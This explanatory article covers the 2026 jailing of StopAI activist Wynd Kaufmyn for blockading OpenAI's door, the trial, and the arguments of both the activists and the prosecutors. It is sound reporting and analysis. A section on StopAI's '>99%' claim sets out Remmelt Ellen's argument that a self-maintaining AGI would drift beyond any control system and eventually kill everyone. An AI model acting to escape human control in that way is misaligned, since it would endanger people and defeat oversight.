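# The jailing of StopAI protester Wynd Kaufmyn and the dispute over civil disobedience against AI companies

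## From the chained door to the county jail

On 14 August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, California, surrendered at San Francisco's Hall of Justice to begin a 14-day jail sentence. Almost eighteen months earlier, she and other members of StopAI, a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area, had sat down outside the chained front door of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and refused to move. A jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, which in California usually carry a fine or up to a year in county jail. News outlets in the United States, Britain and Israel reported that she was, or was believed to be, the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI.

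A trespass case this small would not normally attract attention beyond the courthouse, but this one did because of the reason Kaufmyn gave for her protest. She thinks OpenAI and its competitors may cause human extinction within a few years, and that this entitles ordinary people to obstruct them. San Francisco prosecutors pointed out that police had offered to let her protest from the public pavement a few feet away. Other campaigners share her fear but reject breaking the law to act on it.

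### StopAI and its demand

StopAI (also written Stop AI) wants a permanent global ban on the development of artificial superintelligence. Levy's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* quotes Matthew Hall, the group's interim leader in November 2025, making the demand in nearly those words. Artificial superintelligence means a hypothetical AI system that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy, who heads the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, said such systems would act in the world on their own and outcompete individuals and groups at everything from commerce and engineering to military strategy. Because they would be software, their owners or the systems themselves could copy them by the million.

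The group has varied its wording on what it wants banned. At the February 2025 protest, its members asked the government to shut OpenAI down and to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". StopAI (2025) still used that term in a July 2025 press release. A ban on AGI would stop the companies earlier than a ban on systems that outdo everybody at everything, because a system could count as AGI once it was smarter than most people. StopAI's members seem to treat the two as stages of one project and want neither. Their core argument against both is that nobody can prove a machine smarter than people will stay safe forever, and that nobody should build one without that proof.

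*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter launched StopAI in 2024. Both had belonged to PauseAI, which campaigns lawfully to halt the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore, who leads its separate American counterpart, PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. StopAI's press release lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen, whom most later coverage leaves out.

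Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, had moved to the Bay Area from Seattle. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami. He had protested in similar ways before. In 2022, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling. According to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, StopAI consisted mostly of a handful of people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. It has not grown much since, and its press conferences around Kaufmyn's trial drew about 20 supporters each.

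StopAI's founders split from PauseAI over civil disobedience, which is deliberate, public and usually nonviolent lawbreaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. StopAI practises an indirect form, in which its members break trespass law to protest against something other than that law, as a pacifist might block the road to a missile base. Between October 2024 and February 2025, they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices several times. They were already facing charges over the 2024 protests when they returned in February with a chain.

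### Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn was older than the founders and had a much longer record of protest. She taught for some 40 years at City College of San Francisco, a public two-year college, where she was also a labour organiser. KQED reports that she taught computer science and Democracy Now! that she taught engineering; she may well have taught both. She got to know Rafael Mandelman through the college when he was a member of its board. By 2026 he was president of the city's Board of Supervisors, and she now hopes to win him over to StopAI's cause.

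IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* mentions earlier, brief jail stays that resulted from Kaufmyn's decades of activism over nuclear disarmament, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine. She turned to AI later, and at a press conference in November 2025 she said she had learned from presentations on the subject that "the existence of every human life on Earth" was at stake, on a much shorter timescale than people would think, which she put at one to three years. By the time of her trial, she was one of StopAI's lead organisers.

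Reports give Kaufmyn's age as 68 or 69, and both are right because she was 68 at the verdict in June and turned 69 the day before her surrender. She was 67 when she sat down at OpenAI's door. Shugerman (2026), in *At 69, she’s the first person jailed for protesting AI*, reports that she spent her 69th birthday altering an old pair of jeans, buying coffee and doughnuts for her send-off at the courthouse, and getting ready for dinner with friends.

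### Saturday 22 February 2025

This section relies mainly on KQED, whose reporter Brian Krans photographed the protest, and on the summary of trial evidence in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The District Attorney's office prosecuted the case and won, but its summary agrees with KQED's reporting on nearly everything.

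Before the protest, StopAI said that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The protesters gathered that Saturday afternoon outside OpenAI's offices on the 1400 block of Third Street, in the Mission Bay district. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that they were about to lock the company's doors and invited anyone who agreed to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter made a short speech claiming a right to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to life. He then passed a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it with what prosecutors said was a large Master Lock padlock.

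Several protesters, including Kaufmyn, sat down in front of the chained door. OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove them. The officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. The police cited them, and the blockade ended when the chain was cut.

KQED reported that OpenAI's offices were closed that day, so the chain can't have kept many people, if any, from working, although someone acting for the company noticed and called the police. Both sides have reason to skip over the closure, since StopAI's members say they stopped OpenAI's business and the charges included interfering with it.

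Accounts of the protest differ. Levy writes that three members "chained themselves to the doors" to stop employees from going to work. In the other two accounts, the chain was on the door handles and the protesters sat unattached in front of the doors. Levy, writing in late 2025, also places the event in the previous year, and may have conflated it with an earlier blockade. Other reports mention a sit-in and a chaining in a way that could suggest two protests, but the prosecutors describe both as one protest by the same people, at the same door, on the same afternoon.

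The sources differ on whether Kaufmyn helped chain the door. The District Attorney's announcement says Kaufmyn was convicted for "placing a chain and locking the OpenAI headquarters", and Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) repeats the prosecutors' claim that she helped chain the entrance shut. But the announcement's detailed narrative attributes the chaining to "the protesters" as a group, and the only individual act it attributes to Kaufmyn is sitting in front of the door and refusing to leave. KQED names Reichstadter as the man who fastened the lock. On this evidence, Kaufmyn joined a blockade that someone else had locked.

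Accounts also differ on a smaller point, whether the police arrested the protesters or only cited them. Fox 11, relying on the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests for trespassing, KQED wrote that police detained several people, and the prosecutors use the word "cited". All three words can describe the same event, because police in California often end a misdemeanour arrest by releasing the person with a citation, a written notice to appear in court.

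### Why she stood trial alone

The District Attorney charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner together, and the case took well over a year to reach a jury. TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices* reported that Reichstadter's trial was due in what must have been September 2025, while he was on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, another AI company. The next trial date was 21 November, which a StopAI event page advertised as a "first-of-a-kind trial in history" of three members accused of "repeatedly blockading" OpenAI.

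Only two of the three defendants came to court. Kirchner had fallen out with the group, which accused him of assaulting a member, and he has been missing since. When he failed to appear, Judge Maria Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. The court postponed the trial to 5 December. On the evening of 4 December, Reichstadter, who had announced online that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, entered San Francisco County Jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from its premises. The trial was postponed again to 29 January 2026, and then beyond that date.

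Kaufmyn was the only defendant when the trial finally began, and the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes her on the steps of City Hall an hour before the first hearing, explaining that she had received the court's order to appear only the Thursday before. Kirchner's absence has already been explained, but Reichstadter was out of jail and spoke into the microphone beside her that morning. No published account explains why the court tried her without him or reports how his own case ended. Courts do separate defendants when one has extra matters to answer, so the alleged breach of the order may be the reason, but that is a guess.

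Reichstadter's standing in the group is just as unclear. According to Goldman, StopAI said in April 2026 that it had removed him and Kirchner in 2025. But Gazetteer SF described him at the start of the trial as perhaps the best-known activist "currently affiliated" with the group.

Kaufmyn pleaded not guilty, though she and her co-defendants had never denied blocking the doors. They had said openly that they were going to court to publicise their cause. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to use the necessity defence, which holds that preventing a greater harm can excuse a crime. Her side failed to get OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, but called Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.

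The jury convicted her on every count. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026, listing four offences under the California Penal Code:

- interfering with a business, section 602.1(a);
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, section 602(k);
- unlawful assembly, section 407;
- refusing to disperse at a riot, section 409.

The last of these has "riot" in its title, though nobody has suggested that there was a riot on Third Street. Section 409 covers anyone who stays at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful warning to leave, and section 407 counts two people who meet to do an unlawful act as an unlawful assembly. A seated group that ignores a police warning can therefore fall under section 409.

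Kaufmyn was found guilty on four counts, but Mishaan told reporters that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business interference charge "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Two of the counts mention interfering with a business, but the description fits the first much better than the second, which is a form of trespass. If the first was dismissed, three convictions stand, for trespass, unlawful assembly and refusal to disperse. In August, IBTimes UK and Democracy Now! still listed "interfering with a business" among her convictions, apparently following the June announcement, which came before the sentence and could not have reflected a later dismissal. Her lawyer is the only source for the dismissal, but the claim is specific, public and about a named judge, and there is no particular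 reason to doubt it.

### Fourteen days, or seven

Prosecutors said sentencing would be on 22 June 2026, and no later coverage suggests it was postponed. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. At the start of the trial, she had guessed she would get about 30 days and said she was not worried. The sentence had three parts.

The court sentenced her to 14 days in county jail and ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service. A stay-away order also requires her to keep at least 20 yards (about 18 metres) from OpenAI's headquarters.

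Reports of a "seven-day sentence" and of a "two-week sentence" refer to the same penalty. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days but could expect to serve about a week, because California deducts custody credits for time served with good conduct. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that each day behind bars earns two days of credit. Those two days include the day served, plus one for good conduct. Under Section 4019 of the Penal Code, every two days in actual custody count as four days of the sentence, provided the prisoner does any assigned work and follows the rules.

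She surrendered on Friday 14 August, nearly eight weeks after the date set for sentencing. No published report gives the day she left jail. If the jail counted 14 August as the first day, the seventh was Thursday 20 August, which suggests she was released on about 20 or 21 August. Democracy Now! recorded her speaking from the jail on Wednesday 19 August, which is consistent with those dates.

The stay-away order may be the more lasting part of the penalty. In February 2025 the police had told Kaufmyn that she could lawfully protest for as long as she liked from the sidewalk a few feet away. The 20-yard limit probably covers that sidewalk, so protesting there would now breach a court order. Mishaan said that she would challenge the order at the next court date. There is no public report of a ruling on that challenge or of an appeal against the conviction. Kaufmyn said after the sentence that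 StopAI had already begun to move its demonstrations from the AI companies to City Hall.

### Whether she was the first

Reichstadter went to the same county jail as Kaufmyn eight months before her, for allegedly returning to OpenAI's headquarters to protest after a judge had told him not to. KQED found from jail records that he was still there, without bond, the next day. Most people heard of Kaufmyn as the "first person jailed for protesting AI", which is literally wrong if a night in jail over a protest counts.

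Reichstadter was detained before trial, when the law still presumed him innocent, whereas Kaufmyn had been convicted and was serving a sentence. That distinction is real, and the headline writers presumably had it in mind, but the word "jailed" applies to both cases.

By then, police had arrested many other people at protests over AI. Four days before Kaufmyn's surrender, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). A week before that, *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) described arrests across the United States at protests against data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. Being arrested is different from being sentenced to jail, though, and someone who objects to a nearby data centre may have no view on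 superintelligence.

The more careful outlets hedged. Democracy Now! and IBTimes UK wrote that Kaufmyn "is believed to be" the first, and the headline of ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) has the Hebrew for "the first in the world" in quotation marks. Nobody keeps a worldwide register of such cases, so a short sentence in a magistrates' court could easily have escaped notice. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Kaufmyn is the first person publicly known to have served a jail sentence, after a conviction, for a protest against the development of AI.

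None of the listed offences concerns AI or opinions about it, and according to prosecutors, Kaufmyn could have kept protesting that afternoon without being charged if she had moved to the sidewalk. She went to jail for the way she protested, which she would hardly dispute, since the purpose of her protest was to block the door.

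## The activists' case for blocking the doors

Kaufmyn and her co-defendants stayed at the door because they believed OpenAI was doing something no company has a right to do, and that a lawful protest on the sidewalk would leave the company free to carry on. Their speeches, interviews and leaflets add up to an argument with four premises:

1. The people who run the leading AI companies admit that what they are building could kill everyone.
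2. Nobody can prove that a machine smarter than people will stay safe.
3. Governments could stop the companies and have not done so.
4. People facing an imminent threat to their lives may obstruct it, even unlawfully, if they do so without violence.

The conclusion is that ordinary people may block OpenAI's door. The argument's main strength is that someone who thinks extinction fairly unlikely could still accept it, though StopAI has not always made use of this.

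### Why they think they may obstruct OpenAI

Kirchner and Kaufmyn both cited the AI companies' own warnings. KQED recorded Kirchner saying through his bullhorn that OpenAI should not exist if it was "trying to build something that they admit could kill us all". On the morning her trial began, Kaufmyn told supporters on the steps of City Hall that Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", according to Gazetteer SF. On Democracy Now!, Leahy cited a one-sentence statement, signed in 2023 by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. StopAI says in its pinned Bluesky post that the heads of AI companies "openly admit" the danger, and it has shared an article in which Amodei put the odds of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

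These admissions are real, so StopAI doesn't have to establish the danger on its own authority. But the 2023 statement called for reducing the risk, not for stopping development, and OpenAI says it is developing AGI so that it "benefits all of humanity". An executive might think a technology could kill everyone and still believe the world is safer if a careful company builds it first. Reichstadter answers that the executives are gambling with other people's lives without their consent. During his hunger strike in September 2025, as Wilkins reported in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, he said that none of the companies had a right to endanger "my life, my family's life, all of our lives".

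The demand for proof of safety is harder to assess. Kirchner argued that humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, and that a machine smarter than people might eventually pursue a goal that would wipe them out too. He is right that nobody can prove such a machine will stay safe forever, but nobody can prove that about a bridge or a vaccine either. The demand makes more sense as a rule that developers bear the burden of proof. Engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so StopAI wants the proof before anyone builds the machine.

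StopAI accuses governments of letting this happen. When Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days, he wrote that the companies were flourishing under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments", as Morgan (2026) reports in the magazine UnHerd. Russell, who later testified for Kaufmyn, told the news agency AFP that governments were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". StopAI also claims to act on "the will of the people", citing a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's organisers, thought this was weak evidence because people can answer a poll without committing to anything, and he did not expect most Americans to feel strongly yet. The poll suggests that lawmakers were lagging behind voters, but it does not show whether those voters supported chaining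 doors in protest.

The activists also claim a right to obstruct. Before he locked the chain, Reichstadter told the crowd, "We have a right to protect the ones we love," and called this a "right of necessity". At the November 2025 press conference, Kaufmyn spoke of a risk of extinction within one to three years and asked her listeners to imagine that they believed this too: "what would you do?" That is a fair question for people who say they share her fear but do very little about it. But anyone who sincerely expected a catastrophe could ask it, even if they were badly mistaken, so sincerity isn't enough to justify the blockade unless the belief is also well founded.

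David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, supported the group on this point. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that StopAI's press coordinator described as loosely affiliated with the group. StopAI's members often cite prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton on the danger of AI, but Krueger also endorsed direct action, urging people at the press conference before the trial to take nonviolent action against AI immediately. He said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and the public was expected to "lie down and take it".

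The comparison with a gun makes the claim of self-defence vivid, but knocking a gun aside prevents the shot, whereas chaining one office door doesn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence. StopAI therefore also needs to explain how blocking a door could lead to a ban.

### Surveillance, jobs and war

Kaufmyn's complaints go beyond extinction. In her recorded message from jail, she began with the companies' race to build systems that would take control and might "kill all of us", then turned to what she called the current dangers. She said that AI had fuelled "the genocide in Gaza" and that Israel had used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to track Palestinians to their homes and kill them with their families. She also blamed AI for a "dystopian level of surveillance", a fascist state, lost jobs, suicides, homicides and mass shootings.

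Her politics explain much of this list. She told Morgan that she met Reichstadter and Kirchner at a pro-Palestine protest at Andrews Air Force Base, and started going to StopAI's meetings after they told her about the group. She said the AI problem exists because "we have corporations running the world", and that for her the campaign was about being "anti-establishment" and "anti-fascist". She wants people from every walk of life to stand up to the billionaires through civil disobedience, hunger strikes or whatever else they choose.

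The rest of the group had been moving in this direction too. StopAI's written proposal already listed mass job loss beside extinction as a reason for a ban, but its protests had concentrated on extinction, with a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All" and a similar chant. After Hall became leader in the autumn of 2025, the organisers began to talk more about surveillance, autonomous weapons, jobs and the resources that AI consumes. Hall reasoned that people who get too scared shut down. Kaufmyn said they wanted to be honest about the stakes, "but we don't want the message to be all doom".

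The wider message should appeal to more people and doesn't depend on predictions about machines that don't exist yet, but it fits StopAI's demand less well. A ban on superintelligence would not stop today's surveillance software or bring back jobs that existing systems have already replaced. Kaufmyn also didn't explain what OpenAI had to do with "Where's Daddy?". These complaints support regulating or boycotting particular uses of AI, but the case for a permanent global ban still rests mostly on the fear of extinction.

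Before Kaufmyn surrendered, she told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to "regain your humanity". NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quotes her calling it "unconscionable and reprehensible" that they knew the dangers and carried on. According to ynet, she also said that she was not the one who should be in jail. From jail, she said the executives "don't care about us" and care only about being uploaded to computers and made immortal. She offered no evidence for that motive, but her argument doesn't depend on it, because recklessly risking other people's lives would be just as wrong if the executives meant well.

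### The plan of October 2024

StopAI described its plan for the blockades four months before the chain went on the door. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, published the group's press release on 14 October with his own comments. Members would sit down at noon on 21 October at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street and wait for the police to arrest them. After their release they would block the gate again, and keep doing so until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity. If the jury acquitted them, the group said, they might be able to block AI offices and data centres to their "heart's content".

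They carried out much of this plan. According to StopAI's notice of its first planned trial, Kirchner and Reichstadter were due in court on 6 January 2025 for blocking the Florida Street entrance on 24 September and 21 October, and a road outside another OpenAI office on 12 September. Reichstadter's jailing in December 2025 also followed the plan closely, although by Morgan's account he had left StopAI that August.

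The plan aimed to stop OpenAI's work, gain public attention and win in court. According to the press release, a small group could "very easily" halt the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Ellen was less optimistic. He thought a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention to the company's recklessness, but that stopping AI would take many communities working together to restrict its data, labour, uses and hardware.

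The February 2025 blockade could do almost nothing to stop the work because the offices were closed that Saturday. Even on a weekday, staff who were locked out might have been able to work from home, and the data centres that run AI models are elsewhere. StopAI would have needed to come back day after day with far more people than it had.

The blockade made more sense as a way of getting attention, and holding it on a Saturday was no great drawback. Reichstadter said in November 2025 that blocking OpenAI's doors had "gotten attention around the world". He also credited the blockades with a stunt that month, when an investigator for the defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Altman with a subpoena during a talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The stunt made national news, although a court threw out the subpoena in December. Much of the publicity therefore came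 from the prosecution, and it was uneven. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that attended the press conference on the morning Kaufmyn's trial began. The foreign coverage in August 2026 was mainly about a 69-year-old woman going to jail, and it depended on decisions by the District Attorney and the court.

The blockade also served StopAI's aim of getting into court, because a group must be charged with a crime before it can plead necessity. StopAI said the trial would be the first at which "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI. Blockading an office on a day it is closed can attract cameras and lead to charges, but it makes it harder to argue in court that the blockade prevented any harm.

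Ellen never fully explained why disruption should work. One reader said a complete case for barricading OpenAI would have to show that AI won't become safe by default, that technical research alone won't fix this, and that lawful campaigning won't either. The reader complained that Ellen had focused on extinction and left others to work out the value of disruptive protest. Ellen agreed but said he was too busy to write up the argument. He cited the British climate group Just Stop Oil and the Children's March, a 1963 civil rights protest, as cases where civil disobedience had worked.

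Another commenter on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* summarised the views of Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Hallam argues that it matters little if most people dislike the protesters, provided the protest makes them think about the cause. In his view, an unpopular action also attracts the few people willing to take risks, who are worth more to a movement than passive sympathisers. The authorities must then either ignore the protesters, which lets the group grow, or punish them, which he argues creates sympathy. Under this theory, a jail sentence has some value to the movement, whereas it had none under the plan to win an acquittal. Ellen answered that he had not considered how the group's message might filter out uncommitted supporters. By early 2026, members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring StopAI.

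The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published three days before the February blockade, reported that StopAI hoped to rally 3.5% of the American population, following the example of earlier nonviolent movements. That would be about 12 million people. StopAI's press conferences in 2026 drew about 20 people.

### What an acquittal would have been worth

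The press release presented an acquittal almost as legal permission to block the doors. A reader who had clerked for an appeals court explained to Ellen that it wouldn't be, because one jury's verdict generally doesn't bind any other court. Appeals courts make binding precedent, but the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal, so a win for StopAI would never have reached a court that could set one. Even a favourable precedent would not necessarily have stopped the police from carrying protesters away, or OpenAI from suing them for damages.

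Ellen took this well. He said he too had doubted that one win would let them off every time. He hadn't thought about a civil lawsuit, but said Kirchner had no money to lose and a lawsuit might give them another chance to air their arguments. The reader guessed that the police would probably keep releasing the protesters without a case going to trial. Ellen disagreed, and he was right. The reader also acknowledged that prosecutors who have lost one case may decide not to bring the next, and StopAI could reasonably have hoped for that. Similarly, Kaufmyn's conviction doesn't bind other juries, but prosecutors now know that a San Francisco jury will convict someone for blocking a door.

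### The claim of more than 99%

The press release also said, in bold red type, that the probability of AGI causing human extinction was greater than 99%. Its reason was that nobody could prove AGI would never want something that led to extinction. But being unable to rule something out doesn't make it nearly certain. Ellen himself called the inference "a reasoning leap" and offered a longer argument for the same figure.

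He argued that any complex system working in a messy environment eventually fails in ways its designers did not foresee. An AGI that ran the economy and maintained itself would keep changing, and no control system could track all the effects. Parts and programs that were better at sustaining themselves would spread, and the conditions that suit hardware, such as extreme temperatures, can be lethal to people. He concluded that, over a long enough period, the chance of one of these failures killing everyone would pass 99%.

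The arithmetic works if the yearly risk stays constant. A steady 1% chance of extinction each year adds up to more than 99% after about 460 years. But if the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. One commenter made essentially this objection, saying that a capable AI would look for ways to reduce its own failures, perhaps by dividing control among several systems that could restrain one another. Another pointed out that semiconductor factories are highly automated, yet their faults don't build up until they kill everyone inside, because people and machines correct them. Ellen replied that factories have to stay fairly safe because they depend on living workers, and that an AGI able to maintain itself would lose that constraint. That is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that the yearly risk would stay high enough to make extinction almost certain.

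Some readers were more worried about StopAI's reputation. One wrote that the figure would force even natural allies in PauseAI to distance themselves. Another said that few experts believe it, even among those who worry about AI, and that the group would come across as cranks. A third said that ChatGPT could have written a better press release, but conceded that StopAI would look hypocritical if caught using it. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people take the risk from AI seriously, voted Ellen's post down to minus 13. Ellen accepted most of the complaints about style and admitted that the press release had misused survey figures, but he stood by his conclusion about the long run.

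Ellen's long-run argument also gives little support to the claim of imminent danger that Reichstadter and Kaufmyn relied on. A catastrophe that becomes nearly certain over centuries would justify campaigning for a ban, but would not by itself make chaining a door urgent. Ellen wrote in 2024 that talk of AGI within a year made "no sense" to him. After Kirchner disappeared in late 2025, Ellen publicly asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027, which is within the period Kaufmyn had named.

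StopAI's case didn't depend on the figure. Most people would think it outrageous for a company to take even a 5% chance with everybody's life, and Kirchner claimed at the door only that the product "could" kill everyone.

### From OpenAI's door to City Hall

Kaufmyn said she was surprised that the jury convicted her on all four counts after hearing Russell, and that the verdict left her "disappointed in humans". IBTimes UK reports that she felt "a wave of grief" because she thought her peers had not understood the danger, but later began to feel vindicated as prominent politicians raised similar concerns.

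At the press conference where she announced her sentence, Kaufmyn said StopAI was turning from the companies' executives to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies", according to Gazetteer SF. The stay-away order gave her a practical reason to protest elsewhere, but the change had started earlier. StopAI held its last public event of 2025, a lantern-lit "Vigil for Humanity", outside City Hall while the group was still recovering from Kirchner's disappearance. The verdict then ended its hope that a jury would excuse the blockades.

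In one respect the move was overdue, because StopAI had always asked governments for the ban. San Francisco's supervisors cannot impose a permanent global ban, but they can put pressure on others. Kaufmyn also knows Mandelman personally, and he once came to her divorce party. A separate group, Stop the AI Race, has also appealed to the city. On 17 September 2026, it led dozens of people from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall, where they urged the mayor and the supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026).

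The turn to City Hall is in tension with the argument for blocking doors, which depends on governments having failed to act. If Kaufmyn thinks the supervisors can still be won over, the activists had not exhausted lawful persuasion. StopAI's best reply is that persuasion may take years, and its members don't believe they have that long.

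## The case for prosecuting people who block doors

Announcing Kaufmyn's conviction, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She did not discuss whether AI might kill everyone. In the same announcement, Michael Foley, who tried the case, thanked the jurors because they "stayed focused on the facts of the case and the governing law". The implication is that the jury had to decide whether Kaufmyn had obstructed a business and refused to leave private property, and that her reasons were irrelevant.

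Neither statement contains much of an argument, but the prosecutors' reasoning is fairly clear from the facts they stressed and from what Jenkins said about a larger blockade, on the Golden Gate Bridge, that her office took to trial the same summer.

### The sidewalk a few feet away

The police had offered the protesters the public sidewalk, and Jenkins praised the officers for working to "fairly accommodate the protest". On the sidewalk, StopAI would have kept its bullhorn and its view of the building, and lost only the ability to block the door. On this view, the state prosecuted Kaufmyn for an obstruction she could have ended by standing up and walking a few steps, not for her opinions.

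A right to speak does not include a right to an audience. StopAI could answer that nobody listens to people on a sidewalk, which is often true, as the thin attendance at its press conferences suggests. But almost everyone with an unpopular message has the same problem, and if being ignored entitled people to lock doors, every obscure group in the city could do it.

The people who work behind the door also have rights. The prosecution argued, in ynet's paraphrase, that the right to protest does not include a right to keep others from their workplace. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Reichstadter told the crowd, just before he fastened the chain, that OpenAI was "not a legitimate business". No legislature or court has agreed with him. OpenAI's work is legal, and so are the jobs of its engineers, receptionists and cleaners.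 Most of them have little say in whether the company builds superintelligence.

### How much danger the chain caused

A locked door can kill people in a fire. The 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people, many of them trapped by a locked exit, and fire codes now generally forbid chaining the exits of an occupied building.

But OpenAI's offices were closed that Saturday, KQED reported. In their summary of the trial evidence, the prosecutors do not say that anyone was inside or that anyone was unable to get in or out. OpenAI's 911 call shows that somebody noticed the protest, perhaps a guard at the front desk or someone watching a camera from elsewhere. If a guard was inside, the danger depended on whether there was another way out, which the prosecutors do not mention either.

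Jenkins had much better evidence of danger in the bridge case. On 15 April 2024, pro-Palestinian protesters stopped their cars in a row on the Golden Gate Bridge and stretched their arms through pipes across all four southbound lanes. They blocked traffic into the city for four hours, according to David (2026) in *Golden Gate Bridge pro-Palestine protesters convicted on most charges, but felonies fail*. Many of the people stuck on the bridge testified. CBS News' *Pro-Palestinian protesters who blocked Golden Gate Bridge convicted of misdemeanor charges* reports that after the verdict, Jenkins spoke of surgeons and oncologists who couldn't get where they were going and of a mother who had no water to mix her baby's formula. She also raised the possibility of an earthquake.

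Even in the Golden Gate Bridge case, the defendants' supporters disputed who had caused the danger. Tori Porell, a lawyer at the advocacy group Palestine Legal, said in Truthout's *Latest Case of “Palestine Exception” to Free Speech Is “Golden Gate Defendants”* (2026) that the protesters had planned to let emergency vehicles through and that the police never opened the lane. She may be right, but drivers still spent hours on the bridge. Jenkins said of the bridge protest that there must be consequences when unlawful acts "compromise public safety", and she used much the same language about the StopAI protest, though the concern applies far more to drivers stranded on a bridge than to a closed office.

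A better version of her claim is that people who chain a door often can't be sure who is behind it, so the law can sensibly forbid chaining doors even when the building turns out to be empty, just as it forbids drunk driving on empty roads. Kirchner had also just told the crowd that they would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI, so the protesters presumably hoped the chain would get in somebody's way. These are good reasons to convict Kaufmyn but weaker reasons to jail her, because a sentence should reflect how much harm or risk there was in the particular case.

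### One rule for every cause

A prosecutor who charges protesters with trespass for blocking doors, whatever their cause, doesn't have to decide who is right about AI or abortion. If Jenkins had dropped the case because she, too, feared superintelligence, she would have had to explain to an anti-abortion activist who chained a clinic's door shut why she was prosecuting him. He would also believe that he was saving lives, and many Americans would agree with him. Reichstadter, who once climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, would presumably want the police to cut that chain.

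This is probably the hardest of the prosecutors' arguments for StopAI to answer, but it works only if prosecutors treat all causes alike. Lawyers for the bridge protesters say that Jenkins does not. KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) quotes one of them, Jac Lyons, as saying that "any form of dissent is being punished now in San Francisco". Another defence lawyer, Anthony Gedeon, said that no district attorney had charged false imprisonment or a felony over any of the many earlier protests on the bridge. Porell cited an AIDS protest there in 1989 and a Black Lives Matter protest in 2020, and concluded that Jenkins had targeted the defendants for speaking up about Palestine. Jenkins replied that she encourages people to exercise their First Amendment rights, and that the problem begins when they break the law and put others at risk.

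One of the defence's own comparisons counts against Porell's conclusion. Protesters who blocked the Bay Bridge during an international summit in 2023 received a fine and five hours of community service, according to CBS News. They too were protesting for the Palestinians, and Jenkins was already District Attorney, so hostility to the Palestinian cause can't fully explain why her office has treated some blockades more severely than others. Lyons's broader complaint, that San Francisco has become harsher towards disruptive protest in general, fits the evidence better.

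There is little sign that Jenkins singled StopAI out for its views on AI. In the bridge case, her office treated the protesters' planning as felony conspiracy, a charge that California allows even when the planned crime is a misdemeanour. StopAI had also planned ahead, telling the press that at least six people would risk arrest and bringing a chain and a padlock. A prosecutor who wanted to make an example of the group could have tried the same charge, but Kaufmyn faced only misdemeanours.

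### OpenAI's silence

OpenAI has left the argument to the prosecutors. It did not respond when KQED asked for comment in December 2025, and Altman's lawyer, Gabriel Bronshteyn, declined to comment. The company does not appear to have commented publicly on the verdict or the sentence.

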